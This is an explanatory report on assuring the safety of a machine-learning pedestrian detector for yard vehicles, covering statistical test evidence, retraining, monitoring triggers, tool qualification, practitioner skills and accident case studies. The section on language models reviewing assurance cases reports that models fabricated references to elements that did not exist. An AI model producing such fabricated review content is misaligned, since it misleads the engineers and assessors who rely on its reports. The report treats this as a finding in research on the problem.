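*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* attaches *safety performance indicators* to the claims in an assurance case. Each indicator compares a measurement from operation with a threshold. Leading indicators give early warning, for example by counting low-confidence detections, while lagging indicators count outcomes such as accidents.

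The team tested the method in a driving simulator with a detector for traffic cones at roadworks. In tests before the simulated drives, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gave a belief of 0.956 in the claim about its performance. The team then added some uncertainty to allow for doubts about the data. During a drive, an image violated the indicator if the detector missed at least half the cones within a set distance. The method computed a new opinion from every ten images. For example, one violation in ten images gives a belief of 0.75, a disbelief of 0.08 and an uncertainty of 0.17.

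The update first adds the new evidence to the old, so confidence grows slowly while there are no violations. It then moves some belief directly to disbelief in proportion to the violations. The second step is needed because adding nine successes and one failure to the original counts would lower the success rate only from 95.66% to 95.63%, too little to notice. In the simulation, belief dropped as soon as the detector missed several cones, probably because other cones hid them, and recovered slowly. Belief rose during a drive without violations, and a short night drive left considerable uncertainty.

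This makes the method a responsive alarm, but its output is not a failure probability. It also uses measured performance as the degree of belief in a claim. If the requirement were to find 99% of cones, a detector that found 95.66% of 2,440 cones would almost certainly fail it, yet the method would assign an initial belief of 0.956 to the claim that the detector meets it.

### What the old encounters are worth after retraining

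Suppose the yard's developers retrain the detector with winter images six months after release. None of the original 29,956 encounters count as direct tests of the new detector, because a different network handled them.

If the developers kept the recorded images and did not use them for training or to choose between versions, they can run the new detector on all 29,956. If it has no failures, the result supports the same claim at 95% confidence. Like shadow mode, this replay cannot show what the detector would see after its own output made the vehicle brake. It also cannot test conditions missing from the recordings, such as snow.

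Without recordings, the argument for reuse is that the new detector has the same design and more training data, so it is probably no worse than the old one. Littlewood and colleagues calculate how far such a belief can support a reliability claim for software in general. In one example, the old system's failure probability averages about 1 in 1,000. If an assessor is 90% sure that the replacement is no worse, 100,000 failure-free runs bring its expected failure probability down to 1.14 × 10⁻⁴ in the worst case. A fresh test would support that value at 99% confidence after 40,394 runs. If the assessor is certain, the same 100,000 runs bring it down to 2.63 × 10⁻⁵, which a fresh test would need 175,000 runs to support. The comparison is rough because an expected value is not a 99% bound, but it shows that a 10% doubt can cancel the benefit of the old record.

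They also warn against using the old system's estimate as the prior for the new one, because this is too optimistic even if the new system is certainly no worse. The changes may only have turned a very bad system into a mediocre one, and it takes more failure-free tests to rule out a mediocre system than a very bad one.

For the yard, the conservative Bayesian method needs a belief that the detector misses at most 1 person in 100,000. Starting from a uniform prior, the original 29,956 encounters justify a belief of only 26%. Even if the new detector were certainly no worse, the developers would need about 44,000 new encounters, more than if they started again. But if reviewers found no misses in the six months since release, the old detector's record has grown to about 210,000 encounters and the belief to 88%. Subtracting the doubt about "no worse" from this figure gives the least belief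 that the assessor can have in the new detector:

| Confidence that the new detector is no worse | Belief that it misses at most 1 in 100,000 | New clean encounters needed for 95% belief in "below 1 in 10,000" |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 88% | about 10,800 |
| 95% | 83% | about 15,300 |
| 90% | 78% | about 18,800 |
| 70% | 58% | about 29,200 |

Retraining can introduce new misses, so the figures in the first column are hard to justify. That is the argument for starting again. The fleet of fifty should do so, because even 95% confidence would save it only about two weeks of shadow testing. An owner with a single vehicle would need four years for a new test, and so has a much better reason to use the old record.

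### Changes approved in advance

Developers who retrain regularly cannot wait for a full new approval each time. The FDA therefore lets makers of medical devices submit a *predetermined change control plan* with their original application. If the agency authorises the plan, the maker can carry out the changes it describes without a new submission for each one. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which is not binding, asks for three parts:

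- The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes that the maker plans.
- The *modification protocol* sets out how the maker will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate its performance and release the update.
- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will reduce the risks.

The FDA issued the current edition in August 2025. A year later, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) finalised its own guidance, *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). The IMDRF guidance covers what regulators should consider in their own rules and what a maker's plan should contain, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. The FDA (2026) was still asking for views on monitoring generative AI devices after release.

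A similar plan for the yard could allow the developers to retrain the same network on new images from the same camera, but not to change the camera, raise the speed limit or start work in snow. Each new version would have to handle 29,956 fresh shadow encounters without a miss, and the developers would need to be able to restore the previous version immediately.

Such a plan fixes the test in advance, but it also needs a limit on the number of updates or an error allowance shared across them, because each update is another chance for a version that should fail to pass by luck. The plan should compare every version with a fixed limit instead of with its predecessor. If each update may miss 10% more people than the last, the tenth can miss 2.6 times as many as the original.

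### When to restrict or withdraw the component

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) describes how risk can rise unnoticed while no accident happens. In this process, called *practical drift*, staff relax one safeguard after another to improve performance, and each week without an accident makes the changes seem safe.

Their invented example is an aircraft that steers by camera on the ground and hands over to another system when the camera's estimates go wrong. The handover fails in 8 of 32 flight tests. The operator then delays the handover to get aircraft off the runway faster, and it fails in 4 of 10 cases. The estimated chance of running off the side of the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000 taxi operations, a factor of 1.49. When the operator also delays emergency braking, the chance rises to 24 in 100,000, which is 15 times the original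 value and above the permitted risk. Even then, the chance of completing 1,000 taxi operations without an accident is 79%.

Accidents in the yard would be just as slow to reveal a problem. Suppose, as before, that 1 in 100 missed people fails to step aside and 1 in 10 collisions causes a serious injury. If the miss rate rose to ten times the limit, the fleet would miss one person a day. It would still have a 74% chance of a month without a collision and a 69% chance of a year without a serious injury. Reviewers who counted misses would find about 30 in the first month.

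A threshold for misses must allow for chance. Denney and Pai set theirs at more than 2 failed handovers in 10. If handovers still worked 75% of the time, as in the flight tests, 47% of sets of 10 would exceed this threshold, and staff would soon ignore the alarm. *A Subjective Logic-based method* suggests acting only when a drop in confidence persists, but waiting suits gradual changes and not a clear danger.

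The yard's owner could fix these triggers before release:

| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| The weather or the type of trailer is new to the detector | Keep the vehicle out of these conditions until it has passed a test in them |
| Night work exceeds its share in the test | Recalculate the miss rate, and limit night work if the claim no longer holds |
| The model, camera settings or thresholds differ from the approved ones | Stop the affected vehicle at once |
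| Reviews or the laser scanner stop working | Halve the speed, and stop the fleet if they are not back within a week |
| 3 missed people in 30 days across the fleet | Halve the speed and investigate |
| 8 missed people in 30 days, or a collision after a miss | Withdraw the detector from the whole fleet |

If a detector misses 1 person in 100,000, the fleet has only a 0.4% chance of reaching three misses in 30 days, so three misses suggest that something has changed. If the miss rate is exactly at the owner's limit, the chance of reaching eight misses in 30 days is about 1%. At three times the limit, it is about two-thirds.

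After a withdrawal, people can drive the vehicles while the detector runs in shadow mode. The developers can use its misses to correct it before a fresh test.

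## Skills and tools for safety engineers

An engineer who can calculate that the yard needs 29,956 encounters may still use a failure target copied from another project. Showing that the detector is safe enough involves six tasks, and people with different training tend to make different mistakes in them:

| Task | Typical mistake | Who is most likely to make it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a failure target | Choosing a miss rate that the detector can meet, without working back from injuries | Data scientists |
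| Designing a sample | Testing each condition once, however often it occurs in the yard | Safety engineers |
| Reading an interval | Taking 95% confidence to mean a 95% chance that this detector meets its target | All of them |
| Judging independence | Counting 90 images of one person as 90 tests | Data scientists, who usually score images |
| Questioning a data set | Accepting the labels without asking what the reviewers could see | Safety engineers and independent assessors |
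| Challenging an argument | Checking that the diagram is complete, but not that its claims are true | Independent assessors |

The last column is a judgement based on how these professions usually train and on a few studies of practitioners. None of those studies tested people on the six tasks.

### What practitioners know

*Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) surveyed 49 people who worked on safety-critical systems, 20 of them in the car industry and 14 in aerospace. Sixteen said they could build a machine learning solution, alone or with guidance. Eight said they had no knowledge of the subject, and nobody claimed to be an expert. The respondents rated themselves, and because the survey is old, today's engineers probably know more. Engineers who can train a network also may not know how to design a sample.

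The knowledge is usually spread over several people. For *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023), researchers in Sweden interviewed groups because they knew that they would not find one person with experience in perception software, data science, machine learning, requirements and safety. The participants in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023) also had separate roles, such as data scientist, requirements engineer and functional safety manager.

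Some tasks do not clearly belong to any one of these roles. Practitioners interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) had trouble specifying data, annotations and rare cases, and quantifying quality requirements. In the yard, an instruction to "label every person" does not specify whether a pair of boots visible under a trailer counts as a person. A data scientist may treat this as a minor labelling question, but the answer determines which misses the test can detect.

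*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, 2025) argues that developers of machine learning products seldom look for hazards before harm occurs, partly because the established methods depend on highly experienced safety experts. Independent assessors have this experience but know less about the product. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) mentions that an air traffic control safety case can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers who cannot navigate such a case may check its presentation but not its argument. They also have few good examples to learn from because, according to *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024), researchers often publish methods for machine learning safety cases without a complete case, though SMIRK is a rare exception.

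Even experts disagree about what makes a good defeater, or challenge to a safety argument. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed two safety experts' ratings of 171 defeaters that a language model wrote about an adaptive cruise control and the machine protection system of the Large Hadron Collider. The experts scored how well each defeater described the flaw, where it lay and why it mattered. For the cruise control, their scores for why the flaw mattered matched in 42 of 75 cases, or 56%. Both experts gave most defeaters the top score, so they would have agreed 57% of the time by chance.

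Cohen's kappa measures agreement between reviewers, corrected for chance. It is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it ranged from −0.02 to 0.44 across the two systems and three questions. A company that relies on one reviewer to judge defeaters may therefore get an answer that another reviewer would not give.

A team can combine more skills than any one person has. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) divides safety competence into knowledge of the technology, knowledge of standards, operational experience, understanding of the context, and judgement. The list omits statistics, which most of the six tasks require. The yard's team should therefore include someone who can design a sample, as well as an experienced driver who knows where people crouch.

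### What the official texts require

EASA's concept paper, whose latest final version is still Issue 2, calls for AI awareness training at every level of an organisation, up to top management, and for instructors, examiners, regulators and inspectors. Topics include basic concepts of AI, human factors, ethics, safety management, information security and anything else relevant to a person's post. Applicants must also identify new skills that users will need and assess the risk that users will lose existing ones.

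The list of topics doesn't explicitly include sampling or confidence intervals. An inspector could complete the training without learning how to judge whether test images are independent.

Part 1 of IEC 61508 requires everyone with safety responsibilities to have suitable training, technical knowledge, experience and qualifications. They should have more of these where a failure would do more harm or the design is newer, as with a company's first neural network. Part 2 of ISO 26262 similarly requires skills that match each person's responsibilities. Neither standard defines what someone must know to judge statistical evidence about a trained model, so each company has to decide this itself.

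Regulators have the same problem. In September 2026, EASA suggested that they ask what expertise they need, which evidence they can review themselves and which needs independent assessment. It also proposed internal groups with members from safety, operations, certification, data, cybersecurity, law and human factors.

### Training and whether it works

Much of the freely available guidance, including AMLAS, comes from the University of York. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends AMLAS to systems that learn by trial and error. Simon Burton, York's chair in systems safety, says in Design & Reuse's *Keysight Collaborates with the Centre for Assuring Autonomy* that safety professionals in transport already use the centre's frameworks. The centre and Keysight, a maker of test equipment, plan to develop methods for producing the evidence that ISO/PAS 8800 calls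 for. Certification bodies such as TÜV SÜD offer courses in functional safety.

Engineers use the guidance widely, which shows that they find it helpful, but there seems to be no published trial of whether training makes them better at judging this kind of evidence. Such a trial would be cheap. A trainer could plant ten faults in a test report, such as repeated encounters or labels made by people who could see the detector's boxes. Half of a group of engineers would take the course before reading the report and the other half afterwards. The trainer could then compare how many faults each half found.

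### The tool chain

A project of this size also needs software to keep track of its evidence. At 90 images per encounter, the yard's test set contains about 2.7 million images, which is too many for an ordinary code repository. *Data versioning* tools store the images elsewhere and keep a digital fingerprint of each file in the repository. A test record should list the fingerprints of the images, labels, weights, code and thresholds. If somebody corrects a label, its fingerprint changes, and engineers can see which results to recalculate.

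Under test-set control, developers have no access to the test encounters. They submit a frozen model to a server, which runs the test and returns only a pass or a fail. The server also counts the attempts and rejects any beyond the planned number. Its log provides the register of failed versions that the assessor needs for the assurance case.

Programs for *uncertainty estimation* calculate the bounds, and engineers can check these programs against known answers. For 29,956 encounters without a miss, the program should give an upper bound on the miss rate of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. If it gives about 1 in 8,100, it is using the upper end of a two-sided interval. These checks cannot show whether the encounters were independent.

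Engineers should record the version of their scenario simulator with every result, because an update to its lighting can change what the detector finds.

Field monitoring collects the same measurements in service. EASA wants applicants to decide beforehand which data to record, and to set target values, thresholds and evaluation periods. For the yard, one threshold is three missed people in 30 days.

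Engineers use an assurance-case editor to draw the argument and, for a dynamic assurance case, to link its claims to these tools. When the fleet reaches three misses, the editor could mark the claim about the miss rate and every claim that depends on it as doubtful. This works only for changes that engineers have chosen to measure.

### When a tool needs its own evidence

A fault in one of these tools can make a dangerous detector look safe. *Tool qualification* means gathering evidence that a tool is reliable enough for a particular use. EASA's rule for AI-based tools depends on whether anyone checks the output. A tool may not need qualification if people verify its output fully and independently. If they rely on unverified output in a safety-related activity, it does, with more rigour where the risk is greater. DO-178C follows a similar principle for conventional tools. Applied to the yard,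 the rule gives different answers for different uses of the same tool:

| Tool | Use without qualification | Use that requires qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Bound calculator | A second engineer recalculates every result | The result goes straight into the assurance case |
| Simulator | It suggests situations to stage in the yard | It decides whether a shadow encounter counts as a miss |
| Labelling software | People review every recording | It discards recordings "without people" before anyone sees them |
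| Test server | The assessor repeats the test on a separate system | Its pass or fail is the only result |
| Language model | It adds doubts to a list that engineers wrote themselves | Engineers treat its list of doubts as complete |

ISO 26262 requires engineers to assess whether a fault in a tool could introduce an error into the product or hide one, and how likely somebody is to catch it. This assessment determines a *tool confidence level*, and tools at level 1 need no qualification. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues, 2026) describes tool qualification as one of the largest and least discussed costs of certification. Checking a tool's output is often cheaper. For example, recalculating a result from the bound calculator takes a few minutes.

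Checking the output of a language model is harder. An engineer can read ten defeaters and reject the three that make no sense, but this does not reveal one the model left out. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists trustworthy AI tools as a separate strand of the agency's work, alongside its rules for AI in aircraft.

### Language models that draft or review assurance cases

Researchers have asked language models to find hazards, write arguments and look for flaws. Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, surveyed 14 works for NASA. Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, compared cases from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, with seven written by people. The results of these and other studies are mixed:

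| Task for the model | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions in a hazard analysis | 64% of answers contained useful information | Siddique |
| Carry out a hazard and operability study | 19% to 37% of scenarios were valid, depending on the model | Siddique |
| List control actions that could cause harm | Experts had to correct about half | Siddique |
| Find the known defeaters of 58 claims about the Large Hadron Collider | The model fully identified more than half | Graydon and Lehman |
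| Link the elements of an assurance case as people had | F1 score of 0.18 in one collection and 0.50 in another | Ikhwantri and Marijan |

An *F1 score* combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. Ikhwantri and Marijan's conclusion that the model recovers content better than structure is doubtful. They base it on the generated cases matching 75% to 99% of the elements in the human-written ones, but their published formula pairs elements one to one without requiring any minimum similarity, so a model could score 100% by generating enough irrelevant claims. The lower score came from the collection in which the generated cases were shorter, averaging 17 elements against 24 in the human-written ones.

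The quality of reviews is no easier to measure. Yu and colleagues had four language models write 960 reviews of four assurance cases. DeepSeek-R1 identified an unsupported claim in the case for a drug pump, which said that overdoses were prevented. But all four models sometimes produced fabrications, such as references to elements that did not exist, and their ratings agreed about as often as chance would predict. The team had no reference answers, so the study gives no error rate. They conclude that human reviewers are still needed.

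Rohlinger and colleagues trained a program to rate defeaters automatically and reported an average F1 score of 0.84. The program learned from defeaters the two experts had agreed on, so its score measures how well it imitates them. If both experts wrongly dismissed a defeater, the program would learn to make the same mistake.

The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones are now available, so current error rates are probably lower. But Graydon and Lehman's main objections do not depend on the model. The test cases were small academic examples, some of which the models may have seen in training. Researchers also have not measured how well people supervise such a model, which is a different task from writing an argument. Graydon and Lehman suggest comparing the models with a checklist of common defeaters, which would be cheaper.

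The order in which engineers and AI do the work may matter as much as the AI model. Siddique argues that engineers who start from an AI-written analysis search mainly within its categories, spend most of their time checking it, and doubt any hazard it omits. His figures for these effects are assumptions in a mathematical model, but he cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, raises the possibility that people produce good cases because they struggle with them, and an engineer who accepts a finished draft skips that struggle.

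Siddique recommends, among other arrangements, that the engineers and the model list defeaters separately before a lead analyst merges the lists. The overlap between the lists also gives a rough estimate of how many defeaters both have missed. Suppose the yard's engineers find 12 defeaters and the model finds 10, with 6 in common. The model has found half of the engineers' defeaters. If it has also found half of all defeaters, there are 20 in total, of which the two lists together contain 16. The number missed is probably higher than four, because both are likely to find the obvious defeaters and miss the obscure ones. The overlap can't be used for this estimate if the model has seen the engineers' list first.

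## How engineering organisations have to change

A company with these skills and tools still has to decide whether to release the detector. For ordinary software, a manager can sign a form stating that all tests passed. For the yard, an accurate form would state that the vehicles will overlook people at a known rate, name the person who accepts this, and give their reasons.

That person should see the rate expressed as collisions and injuries. At the owner's limit, and with the collision and injury rates assumed earlier, the fleet of fifty hits someone about every 2.7 years and seriously injures someone about every 27 years. The site director might accept this because human drivers have seriously injured someone in the yard every ten years. Others can check that reason against the accident records and object if the records do not support it.

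The director also needs the power to pay for more tests or keep the vehicles parked, because otherwise they have no real choice about whether to sign.

Five practices make such an acceptance meaningful. The company fixes its limits before testing, keeps the test data away from the people who train the model, gives someone the authority to stop a release, sets aside a budget for evidence, and records the doubts that remain. Four accidents show what can happen without practices like these. Uber's fatal crash in 2018 and Cruise's crash in 2023 involved vehicles that used machine learning. The losses of the space shuttle Challenger and the Nimrod patrol aircraft did not involve machine learning, but managers made mistakes that a company using neural networks could easily repeat.

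### Limits that stay fixed

*Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the presidential commission's report on Challenger, describes how NASA gradually weakened a limit for the shuttle's main engines. Originally, two sample engines had to run without failure for twice the certified time. When turbine blades in a fuel pump began to crack, NASA limited the blades to 1,375 seconds, the running time at which the earliest cracks had appeared. That left no safety margin, and some later tests found cracks after only 1,150 seconds. Officials then argued that only a completely broken blade, not a cracked one, counted as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

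The engines worked on Challenger's last flight, so this change did not cause the accident. But the yard's developers could make the same kind of change by deciding after the test that a miss does not count if the person stepped aside. They should give the assessor a written definition of a miss before the first encounter.

The space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped past a rubber seal in a booster rocket. Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, and managers at 1 in 100,000. On the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one. But 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights had failed, about 1 in 24. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew, and that the chance of success with a crew was "necessarily very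 close to 1.0".

The shuttle had already flown 24 times without a loss. By the failure-free formula, 24 flights support only the claim that fewer than 12% of flights end in a loss, at 95% confidence. Supporting the managers' figure would have taken about 300,000 flights without a loss. Gas had also damaged the seals on earlier flights, and officials took the shuttle's safe return as a sign that the damage was acceptable. Before relying on a number, the yard's director should therefore ask which observations produced it and get an answer to the engineers' doubts.

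### Test data that developers cannot see

Someone outside the development team should run the yard's test server and hold its recordings. That person has to understand how test data can leak into training.

For *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten engineers from two teams at a carmaker. Two designed systems, six prepared data or built and tested models, and two verified the finished functions. The machine learning engineers mostly saw leakage as a problem of how to split the data, while the designers and verifiers thought about whether the data represented conditions on the road. The verifiers described leakage as the same data appearing in both the training and test sets, but a data scientist also included data that are very similar. In the yard, a verifier who checked only for identical files would approve a test set with images from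 the same encounters as the training set.

The teams relied on experience to prevent leakage and usually discovered it because a result looked suspicious. A leak that raised the detector's score by a believable amount could therefore easily go unnoticed.

Separating testers from developers can also make it harder for them to understand each other, which is already difficult. *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (2021), the broadest of the interview studies, covers 45 people at 28 organisations and identifies three main sources of trouble: defining requirements, agreeing on the quality and amount of training data, and combining the work of data scientists and software engineers. *On the Interaction between Software Engineers and Data Scientists* (2024) draws on interviews with two software engineers and two data scientists from one team. The two groups were unaware of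 each other's activities, their plans were not aligned and their documents were out of date.

Safety evidence can become outdated as models change. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and 3 researchers, mostly from the Swedish car industry, for about an hour each. Participants described models that changed faster than the written requirements, and software updates that arrived faster than anyone could verify them. A tester may then check a detector against a requirement that its developers abandoned months earlier.

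These studies record what people say about their own work, and none measured whether separate testers catch more of the dangerous errors. They also contain little about safety engineers. Neither Saeeda and Abraham nor Babu and colleagues list one among their participants. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026) lists none either, although most of the 16 people interviewed, from nine organisations, worked on safety-critical AI.

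The main reason for separation is therefore the statistics of reused test sets. The yard's developers and testers should still write the labelling rules and the definition of a miss together. Only the recordings and the detailed results need to stay secret.

### Authority to stop, and money for more evidence

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the system kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other. After each change it ignored her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path correctly. When it detected the danger, with 1.2 seconds left, it delayed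 braking for a second in case of a false alarm. The human operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, looked up about a second before the impact.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk management as a contributing factor. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because the Volvo's radar might interfere with Uber's. It had also gone from two operators per car to one, which let it run more cars, and it seldom checked the videos of operators at work. Together, these decisions left one person as the main protection against errors Uber expected its system to make.

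Nobody at Uber's self-driving unit had the sole job of assessing that combined risk. The unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations, who lacked experience in safety management, handled safety as an extra duty. After the crash, Uber created an independent safety department and put a second operator back in the car. It also changed the frequency of its radars so that the Volvo's emergency braking could stay on.

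The person who can stop a release in the yard should not report to whoever promised the delivery date, and should review all the safeguards together whenever anyone wants to weaken one. They should be able to stop a release because evidence is missing, without having to prove that the detector is dangerous.

An organisation can stop a release more easily if it has already budgeted for a second test, since even a good detector can fail the first by bad luck. If the permitted 5% error is divided between two attempts, each version has to pass 36,887 encounters without a miss. Two reviewers, each spending 20 seconds per recording, would need about 410 hours in total to review one set of recordings for both attempts, or ten working weeks for one person.

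Managers may be tempted to cut the time for analysis. Siddique reports that some firms advertise AI tools as reducing certification effort by 60% to 80%. He asks whether managers who see a draft analysis produced in minutes will still give engineers time to think about unusual cases. Organisations should budget for that time separately, because a quick draft can look as complete as a careful one.

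### A record of remaining doubt

A British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 after fuel touched a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In its executive summary, reposted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he concludes that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss.

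The people who wrote the safety case assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, including the fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft, but gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. The Ministry of Defence team then classed that hazard as tolerable. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Spending heavily on evidence therefore does not guarantee that anyone will examine it critically.

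The 30-year record was also weaker evidence than it looked. The aircraft had aged, and its in-flight refuelling equipment, the most likely source of the fuel, had been permanently fitted only in about 1989. The yard's owner would make a similar mistake by relying on years of safe operation with an earlier version of the detector.

Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recommends renaming the safety case a "Risk Case". He wants the argument to be that the risks are controlled, rather than that the system is safe, and the document to be short enough for people to use. He also wants operators and maintenance staff to help write it, since hardly any of those who worked with the Nimrod knew it had a safety case.

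The yard's record should list every open doubt, what the yard does about it in the meantime, who accepted it and when that acceptance ends. One entry could record that the brake tests did not cover a full trailer on wet concrete, so the vehicles drive at half speed in rain until somebody tests this. The site director would sign the entry and set a date for the test. The Nimrod review held ten individuals responsible after the accident. Naming the person who accepted each doubt would make responsibility clear while there is still time to act.

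### Does a target make harm negotiable?

People who work in the yard may object that nobody should decide how often a vehicle may overlook them. A rule that a vehicle must stop for everyone leaves no number to negotiate. Once the limit is one miss in 10,000, a manager can ask for one in 5,000, which would halve the length of the test. Organisations may also stop improving a detector once it meets the limit.

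A rule that the vehicle must pass every test sounds stricter, but a vehicle that meets it can still overlook people. Suppose a company stages 200 encounters, the vehicle stops in all of them, and a manager signs that it passed every test. Even if the 200 were a random sample of real encounters, they would show at 95% confidence only that the vehicle overlooks fewer than 1 person in 67. The manager may have unknowingly accepted a risk 150 times the owner's limit. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that the balance organisations strike between cost and confidence is often informal, "if stated at all".

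The reply is a convincing defence of stating the risk. Workers can challenge a limit of 1 in 10,000, ask who chose it and compare it with the accident record, but they can do little with a form marked "passed". The reply does not settle who should choose the limit. The owner gains from the vehicles while the workers bear most of the danger, so the workers' representatives should help set the limit, and nobody should be able to loosen it after seeing the results.

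British safety practice also addresses the worry about allowances by requiring companies to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", the point at which the expense and effort of reducing it further would far outweigh the benefit. If driving more slowly past the loading docks would prevent injuries and add little delay, the yard should do it even if the detector already meets its target.

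### What regulators and assessors need

Regulators can judge a company's evidence only if the company is candid about it. In October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It then failed to detect that she was underneath, misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

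Cruise later published the findings of a law firm that interviewed 88 Cruise employees and contractors. By the morning after the dragging, more than 100 employees knew about it. In meetings with officials that day, Cruise's staff played or tried to play a video of it but did not mention the dragging aloud. In three of the meetings, connection problems probably kept the officials from seeing the video properly. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, and did not correct the report.

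The law firm found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. In 2024, however, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to influence the investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine (US Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). After an accident, a company should state the worst fact plainly in writing, without waiting for officials to ask.

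The facts about an incident also have to reach the people who speak to regulators. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Cruise's remote assistance contractors seemed to know almost immediately that the car had dragged a pedestrian, while its crisis team had to work this out early the next morning.

Some authorities had little capacity to check what companies told them. At the time of the Uber crash, Arizona required a safety statement only for tests without a person in the car, so Uber did not submit one. The state also had no process for verifying the statements it received. By late 2019, 16 developers had sent NHTSA a voluntary safety report, while 62 held permits to test in California. The NTSB criticised NHTSA for not evaluating the reports. The UN rules of 2026 call for far more evidence, but regulators still need staff who can judge it.

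EASA suggests that aviation authorities ask applicants for a system's limits, data sources and test evidence before discussing how to approve it. It also recommends early, non-binding technical talks and asks authorities to consider what access they need for audits.

For assessing the yard detector, access to the raw recordings matters more than a longer test report. Suppose the detector missed three people in 29,956 encounters and the company's reviewers noticed none of these errors. An assessor who rechecked a random tenth of the recordings would have only a 27% chance of finding at least one. It would be better to check every recording in which a laser scanner registered a person and the detector did not, and then a random sample of the rest. The assessor therefore needs the scanner's data, the register of tested versions and enough paid time to examine both.

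### What small suppliers can afford

A supplier with a single vehicle can hardly wait four years for its test encounters. It could shorten the wait by running the detector in shadow mode on several customers' vehicles, if they agreed, but it would have to adjust for differences between their yards. It could also reduce the number of conditions to cover by restricting the vehicle to one fenced lane by day. Uber similarly limited conditions when it resumed testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles an hour. However, the supplier would still need the same number of encounters to support a given failure probability.

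Relying less on the neural network is usually cheaper. A certified laser scanner could stop the vehicle for anything in its path, while the detector only slows it earlier for people. If a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 is then acceptable for the detector, the supplier needs 2,995 encounters without a miss, which one vehicle can collect in five months. EASA's principle that effort should match both the risk and the reliance on the AI supports this approach.

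Language models may also reduce the work of hazard analysis. Hong proposes using them to automate parts of it, with people checking the critical steps. This could help a small company find hazards, but it cannot replace the encounters.

A five-person company cannot set up a separate test department, but a customer or an outside laboratory can hold the recordings and run the test. Fixing the limit in advance and recording the remaining doubts take a few days. If the supplier can afford to test only 3,000 encounters, it should claim 1 in 1,000 and let the owner decide whether the other safeguards are good enough.
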